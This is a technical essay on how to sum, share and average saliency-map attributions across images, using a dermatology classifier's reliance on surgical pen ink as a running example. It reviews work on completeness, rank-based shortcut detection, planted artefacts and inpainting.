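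Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, create alignment by pasting four images into a two-by-two grid, so the image whose class they explain always occupies a known cell. They then sort the maps by the fraction of positive attribution in that cell and average them within percentile ranges, with narrow ranges at both ends. A plain average over all the grids would have hidden the worst maps.

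Summing attributions by region requires accurate borders rather than aligned images. Hinns and Martens widened their masks by two pixels because saliency maps tend to be strongest at the edges of segments and the masks were often too tight. Adding two pixels to each side of a pen line four pixels wide doubles its width, and the added pixels may belong to the lesion. The clinic could compute the artefact sum at several mask widths to see how much it changes.

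### What each summary discards

There are several ways to reduce a photograph to one number before averaging. Only the artefact sum keeps the unit of the output.

| Summary of one photograph | What it measures | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact sum | The amount of output assigned to the ink | The area of the ink and the size of the total |
| Artefact share | The ink's fraction of the total | The amount of output, and the direction of the ink's effect when the total is negative |
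| Share of absolute attribution | The ink's fraction of all attributions, ignoring sign | The direction of every attribution and the link to the output |
| Mean per inked pixel | The attribution of a typical inked pixel | The area of the ink, and so its total contribution |
| Rank among regions | Whether the ink comes before or after other regions | All amounts |

In a test by Hinns and Martens with watermarks added to animal pictures, the mean attribution per pixel was 0.0135 for the watermark and 0.0051 for the animal's mane. These means show that the watermark pixels stood out, but not which region contributed more in total. If the watermark covered 400 pixels and the mane 4,000, their attributions would sum to 5.4 and 20.4.

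Hinns and Martens object that a single global-saliency value, such as 15, is meaningful only when compared with the value for another region or another model. This is right for maps in arbitrary units. A mean artefact sum of 0.25 in log-odds is easier to interpret alone, though comparing it with the lesion's sum is still informative.

Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. Hinns and Martens trained two classifiers of human actions, one on images where the setting reveals the action (climbing on a rock wall, for instance) and one on a more varied set. In the second model, the mean attribution was higher on the person for all three actions they show, and generally lower on rock, water and sea. But if one model's attributions were twice as large throughout, every segment would look twice as important in that model. The order of the segments within each model is safer evidence, so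 Hinns and Martens include each segment's rank in their tables.

### Cancelling signs

Attributions of opposite sign can cancel within a mask and between photographs. Within a mask, the clinic usually wants this cancellation. If some inked pixels add 3 to the log-odds and others subtract 2.5, the ink as a whole accounts for 0.5, whereas adding the absolute values would give 5.5. Hinns and Martens likewise average over a segment before taking the absolute value, so that segments with mixed signs rank low.

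Between photographs, cancellation can hide a strong reliance on ink. Artefact sums of +1 and −1 average to zero, even though ink moved both outputs. *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning* (2023) averages the absolute attributions of each feature over the dataset, which is the default in the SHAP software. For photographs, the equivalent is the mean absolute artefact sum:

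$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N \left|S_{\text{ink}}(x^{(j)})\right|.$$

For the two photographs it equals 1. It has the same unit as the output, but the means for the different regions no longer add up to the dataset's total. The clinic could report it next to the signed mean, which shows whether ink favours one diagnosis overall.

### A reversal with three photographs

Calculating artefact shares requires choosing whether to divide before or after averaging. In the following invented example, two models with complete maps give the same three totals.

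| Photograph | Total | Model 1: artefact sum | Model 1: share | Model 2: artefact sum | Model 2: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.2 | 60% |
| C | 4 | −1 | −25% | −0.4 | −10% |

The pooled share divides the sum of the artefact sums by the sum of the totals. This gives 2/16 = 0.125 for model 1 and 1.8/16 = 0.1125 for model 2, so ink accounts for slightly more of model 1's output. The mean share averages the three percentages. This gives 0.15 for model 1 and 0.20 for model 2, so model 2 appears to rely more on ink by this measure.

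Both calculations are correct. The pooled share is also an average of the percentages, but it weights each photograph by its total, giving weights of 10/16, 2/16 and 4/16. Photograph B, where model 2 has its high percentage, therefore has a weight of one eighth in the pooled share and one third in the mean share. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) explains that, in general, an overall ratio is not the average of the separate ratios. It discusses Simpson's paradox, in which one group does better in every subgroup but worse overall because the subgroups differ in size. Here the two models have identical totals, so the ranking reverses only because of the choice of weights.

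The mean absolute artefact sums are 1.33 for model 1 and 0.87 for model 2. By this measure, ink changes model 1's output more, partly because it has a larger effect on that model's output for photograph C. In the signed sums, C offsets some of the effect on A and B.

The pooled share is the right summary of how much of the dataset's total output the ink accounts for. The mean share is suitable for describing the typical photograph, provided that no photograph's total is close to zero.

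### Totals near zero

Suppose model 1 is also tested on a photograph D, where the ink adds 0.5 to the log-odds and the other regions subtract 0.49. Nothing about this is unusual, but the total is only 0.01, so the artefact sum of 0.5 is a share of 5,000%. Including photograph D raises the mean share from 15% to 1,261%, but the pooled share only from 12.5% to 15.6%.

Removing such photographs isn't a good solution. If the baseline has log-odds near zero, a total near zero means the classifier was undecided, and a small contribution from the ink may have decided the diagnosis. The median share is less sensitive to single extreme values and would be 35% here.

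The sign of a share doesn't show whether the ink raised or lowered the score unless all the totals are positive. If the total is −2, an artefact sum of +1 gives a share of −50%, although the ink raised the score, and an artefact sum of −1 gives a share of +50%.

Pooling doesn't always help, because totals of opposite sign cancel. In a dataset with as many benign as malignant lesions, the log-odds may be about −3 and +3, so their sum is close to zero even though no single photograph has a small total. Dividing by the sum of the absolute totals, as in the pooled completeness error of Michiels and colleagues, avoids this cancellation. With totals of 3 and −3 and artefact sums of 0.5 each, the result is 1/6, or 17%. Reporting the mean artefact sum in log-odds avoids the division.

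### Relevance mass

Shares of absolute attribution can't exceed 100%, and they are undefined only for a map that is zero everywhere. However, completeness no longer determines the denominator. Two complete maps of the same photograph, both summing to 3, might assign 2 and 1, or 12 and −9, to the inked spot and the rest of the image. The absolute total is 3 for the first map and 21 for the second, so the ink's share of it is 67% or 57%. The ink's artefact share, which divides by the signed sum of 3, is 67% or 400%.

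Relevance mass accuracy is a measure of this type. Arras and colleagues introduced it to test saliency methods on their scenes of coloured shapes, where they know which object each question is about. They divide the sum of the values on that object by the sum over the whole image. The values must all be positive, so they tried ten ways of merging the three colour channels, and adding the squares of the channel values worked best for this measure. A pixel with channel attributions of 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 adds nothing to the original total, but adds 0.14 after squaring.

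Squaring also increases the weight of the largest values. If the object has an attribution of 3 and three other pixels have 1 each, the object has 50% of the original sum and 75% of the sum of squares. The relevance mass is therefore not the fraction of the output that the object accounts for, even though Arras and colleagues had checked that their integrated gradients were nearly complete. They were testing whether the map's strongest values lie on the right object, and squaring is acceptable for that.

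For single-object questions that the network answered correctly, the mean relevance mass was 0.85 for LRP, 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.43 for gradient×input. When Arras and colleagues kept only objects of more than 1,000 pixels, the means rose to 0.91, 0.80 and 0.77, so much of the apparent difference between methods depended on object size. For the clinic, a dataset with thicker pen marks could have a higher relevance mass on ink even if the ink had no greater influence on the diagnosis.

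Their second measure, relevance rank accuracy, is the fraction of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. A thin line can therefore score 1, which it can't on the ink study's peak saliency, because that measure always takes the top 2% of pixels even if the line covers fewer. Relevance mass varied more between images than rank accuracy because a few extreme pixels outside the object can make up a large part of the sum.

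### Per-image scaling in MorphoSHAP

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) describes regions in the same terms across images, without needing a mask for each artefact. It decomposes each image into connected light and dark shapes and computes Shapley values with the shapes as players, replacing absent shapes with mid-grey. It also gives each shape one of eight sizes and one of six geometric labels, such as "circle" or "elongated". A small circle has the same description in every image, so researchers can average its contributions across the dataset.

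Before averaging, they divide the contributions in each image by the sum of their absolute values:

$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_k |\phi_k| + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Like the $\ell_1$ scaling of whole maps, this erases differences in size between images, so the averages no longer measure amounts of output. It is still reasonable for finding out which shapes usually support a class.

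They then average the positive and negative contributions separately, so that support in one image can't cancel opposition in another. The clinic could do this without the scaling. For model 1 in the three-photograph example, the positive artefact sums total 3 and the negative ones total −1, which is more informative than the net value of 2.

Shapes can lie inside one another, and a pixel's value in the heat map is the sum of the contributions of all the shapes that contain it. A shape of 1,000 pixels that contributes 0.4 to the logit adds 0.4 to each of those pixels, which raises the map's sum by 400. Sums over a dataset should therefore use the list of shapes rather than the heat map.

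*MorphoSHAP* gets its global results by counting how often each geometric type had the highest attribution. In satellite images of residential areas, for example, complex shapes had the highest attribution 80% of the time. These figures need checking, because the one for rectangles in street signs is 46.2% in the text but 10% in the accompanying table. The labels would also be too broad for the clinic's purpose, because a pen stroke and a hair are both elongated.

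### Attributions that sum to a prediction score

Lelièvre and Chen wanted dataset-wide attributions that add up to a measure of how well the model predicts. They chose the correlation between the model's outputs $f(x)$ and the true values $y$:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\mu_f)(y-\mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations over the dataset. If the maps are complete, $f(x)$ equals the sum of the attributions plus the mean output on the baselines. Substituting this into the formula leaves some constants multiplied by $y - \mu_y$, and these vanish because $y - \mu_y$ averages to zero. What remains is

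$$\rho = \sum_i \rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[a_i(x)\,(y-\mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_y}.$$

Each $\rho_i$ is the Integrated Gradient Correlation of input $i$. The values for a region can simply be added. The baseline term vanishes only if it is the same for every image, which Lelièvre and Chen ensure by averaging over baselines drawn from the whole dataset. (They used 32 baselines and 32 integration steps.)

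The derivation depends only on the sums being complete, so it also works for masks whose position varies from image to image. For example, a dataset might contain four photographs, two malignant ($y = 1$) and two benign ($y = 0$), with a baseline output of zero.

| Photograph | True value | Ink | Lesion | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
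| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between output and truth is 0.89. The lesion accounts for all of it and the ink for none, even though ink added 1 to the score of two photographs. The ink was equally common in both classes, so it didn't help the classifier distinguish them. If the ink were instead on the two malignant lesions, the outputs would be 3, 3, 0 and 0, the correlation would be 1, and the ink would account for a third of it. The mean artefact sum is 0.5 in both cases.

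Integrated Gradient Correlation therefore measures how much an input contributes to correct predictions on a particular dataset. A shortcut that works on that dataset gets a positive value, and a harmful one can get a value of zero or less. The clinic could use the method to study the classifier's performance, but a value near zero would not show that the classifier does not use ink.

Lelièvre and Chen applied the method to brain scans of eight people who had looked at photographs. Their network predicted properties of each photograph from activity in the visual cortex. Its predictions of image contrast had a correlation of 0.56 with the true values. The first visual area, V1, accounted for a large positive part of that correlation, while V2 and V3 had negative sums. They argue that removing V2 and V3 would not necessarily improve the predictions, because these areas may correct overestimates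 from V1. This caution is reasonable, since a network without those areas would have to learn a different way of combining the rest.

They also tested a digit classifier with over 99% accuracy. Some of the largest values were on blank pixels, such as the centre of a 0, where other digits often have ink. Integrated gradients for single images showed similar patterns, but their positions varied, and it was unclear how to combine them.

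One can also divide the variance of the output among the features. According to *Regional Explanations* (2026), global Shapley effects can be read as percentages of this variance, while the meaning of ordinary Shapley values for single predictions is less clear. Global Shapley effects are the Shapley values of a different game, in which the value of a set of features is the fraction of the output's variance that one can predict from those features alone. They are not sums of maps. Ink that raised every score by the same amount would explain none of the variance.

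### Rank profiles in OSCAR

All of these sums depend on the size of the attributions. OSCAR, from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, uses only their order. It tests whether a classifier relies on cues connected with a sensitive attribute, such as a patient's sex, and doesn't need a mask that shows where the cues are. The procedure has five steps:

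1. Take the model under test, and train two more. One learns the same task from balanced data, and the other learns to predict the sensitive attribute.
2. Make a saliency map of every test image with each model.
3. Divide all the maps into the same regions, average the attributions in each region, and rank the regions within each image.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the images. The result is one rank profile per model.
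5. Fit the profiles of the tested model and the attribute model to the balanced model's profile with a straight line, and correlate what the fits leave unexplained.

The last step gives a partial correlation. A high value means the tested model differs from the balanced model in the same regions as the attribute model does.

Achara and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation of a model's region scores leaves its profile unchanged. They could therefore use Grad-CAM maps with negative values removed and each map scaled to the same sum, although these steps would have made a comparison of attribution amounts invalid. They also tried averaging the attributions over the dataset before ranking, and found this less informative.

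They tested OSCAR on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. For the faces and X-rays, they made the shortcut predict the label almost perfectly. Of the 10,000 training faces, 4,975 were blond women, 4,975 were men with other hair colours, 25 were blond men and 25 were women with other hair colours. The set of brain scans included only two women with Alzheimer's disease. The table gives the partial correlations, with ranges across different splits of the images.

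| Images | Task | Sensitive attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | Blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Brain scans (ADNI) | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | not tested |

The correlations fell as Achara and colleagues added images from the rare groups. When these images made up 40% of the training set, the correlation was negative for faces and closer to zero for X-rays. For faces, the regions behind the original correlation included the lower half of the face, which is a plausible cue for gender. The X-ray regions were more spread out.

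A comparison with the models' internal features supports using attributions here. A simple classifier could predict gender from the biased face model's features with an AUROC of 0.982, but it did almost as well with features from the balanced model (0.972), which was much more accurate on its worst group. We therefore can't tell whether a model relies on gender just by finding that its features contain information about it.

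The partial correlation doesn't measure how much the model relies on the shortcut, because correlations don't depend on scale. A tiny departure from the balanced model can give the same value as a large one with the same pattern. The significance test, which shuffles the regions, is probably too lenient. A standard Grad-CAM map from ResNet50 has only 49 cells at this image size, and Achara and colleagues divided the enlarged map into 64 or more regions, so neighbouring regions are far from independent.

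A direct intervention gives stronger evidence that the profiles identify the right regions. Achara and colleagues reweighted the network's late features, weakening those in regions linked to the attribute and strengthening those in regions linked to the task. On faces, this raised ResNet50's accuracy on its worst group from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled weights left it at 21.1% on average. On X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet50 and fell slightly for InceptionV3. Achara and colleagues suggest that fluid around the lungs appears in different places, so a fixed map can't target it well.

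OSCAR requires roughly aligned images for the same reason. Ink can be anywhere in a skin photograph, so a median rank for the top left corner would be useless. The clinic could instead rank the ink against the lesion and the bare skin within each photograph, as Hinns and Martens do with their segments. These ranks would still be correct even if a method kept 30% of the total in one photograph and 80% in another, as long as it reduced every region of a photograph by the same factor.

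## What a complete map shows about reliance on an artefact

Completeness fixes the total of a map but not how much of that total is assigned to the ink. Sarpong and Commey point out that the completeness of integrated gradients follows mathematically from its definition, whatever the data. The clinic therefore can't tell from a completeness error of zero whether its classifier uses ink.

### Rescaling any map to the right total

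Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, show how little completeness demands by itself. Take any map whose attributions have a nonzero sum, and multiply every attribution by

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{\sum_i a_i(x)}.$$

A map is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the classifier's output on the image and its output on a baseline. Even a flat map, in which every pixel has the same attribution, can be complete. If the output is 0.8 higher on a photograph than on the baseline, and the photograph has 50,000 pixels, each pixel gets 0.000016. The attributions on ink covering 5% of the photograph then sum to 0.04, even if the classifier ignores ink.

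Rescaling multiplies the artefact sum and the total by the same factor, so the artefact share doesn't change. In the flat map, that share is the ink's share of the area. The factor can be very large if positive and negative attributions nearly cancel. For example, attributions of 3 and −2.9 become 24 and −23.2 when the required total is 0.8. A small completeness error is therefore evidence of accurate calculation only if the method doesn't rescale its maps at the end.

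### Matching the sums to parts of the image

Weiss Haddad and colleagues propose a stronger requirement called local completeness, under which the attributions in a region should sum to the model's response when every pixel outside that region is black. The response is the model's output minus its output on a black image.

Their example is a photograph of a great grey owl with a response of 0.8. Three copies have different areas blacked out, none of them covering the owl, and the response stays at 0.8. Local completeness requires the attributions of the visible pixels in each of the four images to sum to 0.8. A central stripe containing the owl is visible in all four, so a map that spreads 0.8 over the stripe and assigns zero elsewhere meets the requirement. A flat map, which spreads 0.8 evenly over the whole image, fails because the visible attributions sum to only 0.6 in a copy with a quarter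 of its pixels blacked out.

Their method, SLOC, draws a set $M$ of random masks made of patches and runs the classifier on each masked image $x^m$. It then adjusts the map by gradient descent to reduce

$$\frac{1}{2|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\frac{1}{|m|}\Big(r(x^m)-\sum_i m_i a_i\Big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the response, $m_i$ is 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one, and $|m|$ is the number of visible pixels. The difference in brackets is the completeness gap. Dividing by $|m|$ shares out the correction. With a single mask that shows 1,000 pixels and has a gap of 0.1, one step at a learning rate of 1 adds 0.0001 to each visible pixel, which closes the gap. Two further penalties favour small attributions and smooth maps.

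Weiss Haddad and colleagues compared SLOC with 14 other methods. In one test, they revealed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how fast the class probability rose, then deleted them first and measured how fast it fell. On DenseNet-201 and 10,000 ImageNet images, SLOC's combined score was 51.4, compared with 46.7 for the next best method, 44.9 for Grad-CAM and 32.9 for integrated gradients. Grad-CAM scored higher than integrated gradients even though integrated gradients is complete and Grad-CAM isn't complete in general, which supports their view that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. The test probably favours SLOC because SLOC learns its maps from partly hidden images.

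FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds, is fairer in this respect because its classifiers also see birds with missing parts during training. SLOC still came first there, by 0.78 to 0.73 on ResNet-50 and by 0.88 to 0.87 on a vision transformer. SLOC did less well at outlining objects, where another method overlapped more with human annotations (0.66 against SLOC's 0.56).

SLOC maps are less suitable for summing over a dataset, because the gaps usually can't all be zero. Suppose two strokes of ink together raise the response by 1. If the response requires both, each stroke alone gives 0, and no pair of attributions can fit all three responses. With the three masks weighted equally and no penalties, minimising the loss gives each stroke 0.25, for a total of 0.5. If either stroke alone is enough, each gets 0.75, for a total of 1.5. The ink's joint effect is 1 in both cases, but one artefact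 sum is three times the other. Kernel SHAP fits a similar regression with the total held fixed, and gives each stroke 0.5 in both cases.

### Why a complete map cannot depend only on the local model

Even a method that always has the right total can give different attributions to inputs that the model treats alike. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this by counting. In a region where the model follows one linear formula, $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$, the formula consists of $D$ weights, one per pixel, and a constant. That makes $D+1$ numbers, but a map has only $D$. If the map depends only on the local formula, two different formulas must share the same map. (Strictly, this requires attributions that vary continuously with the weights, because a discontinuous rule can pack two numbers into one.)

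Completeness, in Srinivas and Fleuret's broad sense, requires a rule that recovers the output from the map and the image. The rule can return only one answer for a given map and image. But two different linear formulas give different outputs for at least one image in the region, so the rule must fail for at least one of the formulas.

With a baseline, the rule has to recover $f(x) - f(x')$, and the same problem arises if the photograph and the baseline are in regions with different constants. Srinivas and Fleuret list two exceptions. All the constants are zero if the network has no biases, and the constant cancels if the photograph and the baseline are in the same region.

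The lower region explains the attributions in their example, where the output is $3x_1 + x_2$ when both inputs exceed 1 but $x_1 + 3x_2$ when neither does. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline follows the diagonal from (0, 0). On the way to (4, 4), it spends a quarter of the line in the lower region and three quarters in the upper one. The average gradient is therefore

$$\tfrac14(1,3)+\tfrac34(3,1)=(2.5,\ 1.5),$$

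and multiplying by the distance of 4 gives attributions of (10, 6). On the way to (1.5, 1.5), two thirds of the line is in the lower region, so the average gradient is about (1.67, 2.33) and the attributions are (2.5, 3.5). Both maps are complete, with sums of 16 and 6.

If the first input were ink, its artefact share would be 62.5% at one point and 42% at the other, although the same linear formula applies at both. Srinivas and Fleuret consider this counter-intuitive. The shares differ because integrated gradients measures the change in output along the whole line from the baseline. With a baseline of (1.1, 1.1), which is in the upper region, the attributions at both points would be in the ratio 3 to 1, like the weights.

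So if the artefact's share differs between two photographs, the clinic cannot conclude that the classifier responds differently to small changes in the ink.

### An impossibility theorem about local changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, ask whether a user can tell from attributions how a model behaves near an input. The user chooses between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises if this feature increases slightly" and "the output falls". Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of its attributions for each model. For such methods, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

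The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the class of models includes some that behave differently near the input and compensate elsewhere, which is easily true of neural networks. The second is that the baseline is not confined to the small neighbourhood around the input.

Three models with one input show how this happens. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Slope at 2 |
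|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(0, x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(x, 3-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in all three models, even though a small increase in the input leaves the first model's output unchanged, raises the second's and lowers the third's. Adding the same function of other pixels to all three models would add the same attributions to each map, so the maps would still be identical.

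Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to spurious features by asking whether the output changes when the feature changes slightly. If the input in the table is the amount of ink in a spot, a small change in the ink affects only the second model's output. A user who sees only the map can't tell which model produced it. In experiments on eight datasets, complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing at tasks of this kind.

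The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like the models in the table. It also concerns local changes, whereas the clinic wants to know what happens if the ink is removed completely. If bare skin corresponds to the baseline of 0, removing the ink lowers all three outputs by 1, as the attributions indicate. But if bare skin corresponds to 1, removing the ink lowers the second output to 0 and leaves the first and third at 1. The attributions then don't help predict the effect of removal, because the baseline doesn't represent skin without ink.

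Running the model on altered inputs can answer questions about its local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove how many runs are enough for a given reliability, and in one of their calculations the number is about 20,000. A single gradient would distinguish the three models in the table, because it isn't complete and so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The clinic needs only two runs per photograph to measure the effect of removing ink, provided it has a version without the ink.

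### Tests with planted artefacts

Researchers can check saliency methods on trained networks by planting an artefact in the training data, so that they know what the network has to use. Zhou, Booth and colleagues did this with photographs of similar bird species in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). They replaced the species labels with random ones, then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Only the alteration predicted the label, so a network with high accuracy had to rely on it.

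Of 100 trained networks, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy. For these, close to 100% of the absolute attribution was expected to fall in the area where the alteration could appear, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the area covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%.

This is a poor result for anyone who uses heat maps to look for artefacts. Its implications for artefact sums are less clear, because the measure ignores the signs of the attributions. If the altered area has an attribution of 1 and the rest of the image has attributions of +0.225 and −0.225, the altered area's share of absolute attribution is 69%, but the artefact share is 100% because the other two attributions cancel. High accuracy also doesn't rule out that the rest of the image has some influence, since a bird's plumage can change a network's logits without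 changing the predicted label.

The same study varied the probability $r$ that an image kept its original label. At least $1.5 - r$ of a nearly perfect network's performance, measured by Shapley values, must then come from the alteration. This is 70% at $r = 0.8$. The share of attribution that SHAP assigned to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its shares for the other alterations showed no such trend.

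Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions distinguish a useful artefact from a useless one. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same data. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In the second, it appeared on half the images of each class, and in the third it never appeared. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, because their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was equally common in both classes.

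A test image's average absolute attribution in the watermarked area, divided by its average over the whole image, was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever data the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the saliency method. Whether the watermark had been informative in the training data or equally common in both classes explained only 2% to 3%. Networks trained without any watermarks had the highest ratios.

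Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect the visual prominence of the watermark. A further experiment supports this. They reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks that were about as accurate as the originals. The watermark now lowered the ratio for LRP with the epsilon rule and for a variant of SHAP. It also lowered the ratio for integrated gradients, except on networks trained on images without watermarks. An all-zero baseline is white under this encoding, so a bright watermark counts as nearly absent.

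Part of the finding may result from how the study measured attribution. An uninformative watermark can still change a network's output, for instance by making whatever is underneath harder to recognise, and a faithful map would assign it some attribution. Absolute values also hide the direction of the effect. If the watermark's pixels consistently raise the "dog" score in one network but raise and lower it in another, the two networks can have the same ratio but very different artefact sums. The study is still strong evidence against using shares of absolute attribution to detect reliance on a watermark.

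### Artefacts that are missing from the photograph

A classifier can also use the absence of an artefact. If it has learned that benign lesions usually have ink, it may raise the score for "malignant" when ink is missing. The artefact mask is then empty, so the artefact sum is zero however strong the effect. Because a network can rely on absence, Zhou, Booth and colleagues counted attributions in the whole area where an alteration could have appeared, even for images without one. They found that saliency methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

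In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the corner of the training images of sheep but not in the test images. The network then often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one such image, since there was no square to highlight.

Their alternative traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images. For a training image and a test image, they compute

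$$S=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's loss on an image and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. A positive $S$ means that learning from the training image also reduces the loss on the test image. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels then shows which of them affect this score. In the sheep example, the resulting map highlighted the red square.

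They tested the method more systematically on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, using the classes dog, ship and automobile. They added a coloured patch to a fraction of the training images of dogs and trained a new network for each of 17 fractions from 0% to 100%. As the fraction rose, the networks misclassified more ships with the patch and, at higher fractions, more dogs without it.

For each fraction, Bacha and George took five test images of ships with the patch and, for each one, the ten training images that most opposed the correct prediction. They then measured what proportion of the top 10% of pixels in the training images' maps lay on the patch. This proportion also increased with the fraction of patched dogs. The result suggests that the method can detect growing reliance on an artefact, although it rests on a few test images and one small type of network. The measure is based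 on pixel ranks in training images, so the clinic can't use it to add up amounts of output.

### Removing or adding the artefact

Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out that if an artefact is known in advance, one can compare the model's predictions with and without it. Saliency maps are mainly useful for finding artefacts nobody anticipated. The clinic already knows about the ink and has a mask showing where it is, so it should consider measuring the effect directly.

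If the baseline is a copy of the photograph with clean skin in place of the ink, only the ink pixels differ, so their attributions from integrated gradients or Shapley values sum to the drop in output when the ink is removed. But the clinic can get the same number without a saliency map by running the classifier on both images and subtracting.

With any other baseline, the artefact sum and the effect of removal can differ, even if the map is complete. Treat the ink and the lesion as two players in a Shapley calculation. The ink's value is

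$$\tfrac12\big[(f_{\text{both}}-f_{\text{lesion}})+(f_{\text{ink}}-f_{\text{neither}})\big],$$

which is the average of two measured effects: removing the ink from the photograph, and adding it to skin without a lesion. In the table, the output is 0 with neither and 2 with both.

| How the classifier combines them | Ink alone | Lesion alone | Effect of removing ink | Effect of adding ink to bare skin | Artefact sum |
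|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The artefact share is 50% in all three rows, but removing the ink lowers the output by between 0 and 2. The clinic needs to know the effect of removing the ink to find out whether a patient's diagnosis depended on it. That effect alone could also mislead the clinic, because in the second row removal changes nothing even though the classifier has learned to treat ink as sufficient evidence. Zhou, Booth and colleagues raise the same objection to tests that delete one feature at a time. Adding ink to photographs that have none would reveal this reliance, and would also detect a classifier that uses the absence of ink.

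*Auditing Sybil* (2026) computes attributions from generated edits to regions of lung scans. In one benign case, half of the predicted cancer risk came from the joint influence of two electrodes attached to the outside of the patient's chest.

### What the editing itself can change

A measured change in output reflects everything the edit changed, not only the artefact. Srinivas and Fleuret found that blacking out the highest-ranked pixels often changed a network's output about as much as blacking out random ones, because black pixels create sharp edges that disrupt its output.

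Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a similar problem in chest X-rays. They studied one attention head, a component that determines which image patches a vision transformer draws on. In 123 of 200 X-rays, this head attended much more to the top-left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, than to the lungs. When they covered the corner with a uniform grey square, the head attended to the corner even more, because the square stood out.

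They then used inpainting, which fills the area with texture resembling the surrounding tissue. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. In the 123 affected images, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, while in the other 77 it hardly changed (0.99). The unaffected images serve as a control and suggest that inpainting alone doesn't shift attention to the lungs.

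These results concern attention, not diagnoses. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the head in a classifier trained on X-rays, 10 of the 200 diagnoses changed, about equally often in affected and unaffected images. They argue that other heads carry the same information. Another possibility is that the text has little influence on this classifier's diagnoses. Comparing the diagnoses before and after inpainting would test this more directly than switching off heads.

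The best edit depends on the classifier. For vision transformers, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recommends excluding patches from the attention calculation instead of painting over them. This avoids a grey square, but excluding a 16 × 16 pixel patch that contains a thin pen line also excludes skin or part of the lesion. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) replaces edited regions with pixels from the original photograph, which requires a matching pair of original and edited images. Filling the regions with a diffusion model would not have worked, because such a model leaves the traces that the paper's classifiers detect.

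Inpainting a skin photograph to remove ink may blur the border of a lesion where the ink crosses it, and the classifier may use that border for its diagnosis. The clinic could estimate the effect of the editing alone by inpainting an uninked area of the same size and shape, at a similar distance from the lesion. If this changes the log-odds by 0.1 on average and removing the ink changes them by 0.4 in the same direction, then roughly 0.3 of the change is due to the ink. Where the ink lies on the lesion, no such comparison area exists, and a photograph taken before the surgeon marks the skin would be much better evidence.
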